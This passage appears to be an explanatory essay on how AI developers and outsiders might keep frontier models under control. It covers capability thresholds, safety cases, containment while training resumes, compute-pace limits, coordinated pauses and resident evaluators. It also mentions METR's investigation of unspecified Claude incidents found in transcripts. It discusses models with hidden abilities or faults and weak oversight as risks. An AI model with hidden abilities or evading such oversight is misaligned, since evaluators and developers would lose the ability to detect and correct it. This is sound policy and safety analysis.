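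Developers can add a margin by acting before a model reaches the threshold. To do this, they need to know which abilities to watch and assume that no model will go from below the margin to far above the threshold between tests, but they don't need to know when a model will reach the threshold. Developers can also change the thresholds themselves, as Anthropic did in August 2026 for automated AI research and novel weapons.

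A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same form. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known faults do little expected harm, and that severe and pervasive unknown faults are very unlikely. The last claim rests partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that abilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", which would make that experience a poor guide. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

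Such a case is harder to make before training continues than before a release, because developers cannot yet test the model, as they could before a release. They must assume either that it will resemble the last one or that their containment will hold whatever it is like. OpenAI's decision to resume training without internet access depends mainly on containment.

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to go ahead. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson said that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that specific rules or laws would not fix this without a change of culture.

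### Limits on pace and resident evaluators

Slowing down requires less foresight than setting a threshold or making a safety case, because with more time between capability levels, developers can find faults they failed to predict. But whatever they limit has to restrain capability. Suppose they agree that each year's largest training run may use at most twice the computing power of the previous year's. If algorithms also become three times as efficient that year, as they recently have, effective computing power can still grow sixfold.

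Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This would take an agreement between companies in several countries on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The companies would also need a way to check on one another, which is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A company can pause alone immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would mostly change who is in the lead. Mowshowitz relays a critic's complaint that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance about the risks.

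Stan reports a September warning from more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, that the opportunity to act may disappear once an intelligence explosion begins. If each generation of AI took only weeks, governments would not have time to negotiate a limit after noticing they needed one.

Resident evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for long enough to see its records, staff and models, including models it never releases. They could have affected METR's estimate of the speed of research, for example, because it concerned an internal model that was different from the one the public received. Resident evaluators have to be present when a model reaches the next capability level, recognise what has changed, and have some way of getting the company to act, but they don't have to predict that level.

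METR's investigation of the Claude incidents is a temporary version of this. The initial agreement is for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The arrangement was useful before the investigation had properly started. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It discovered the fourth, which dated from January, while gathering transcripts to send to METR. It then searched a broader selection of about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.
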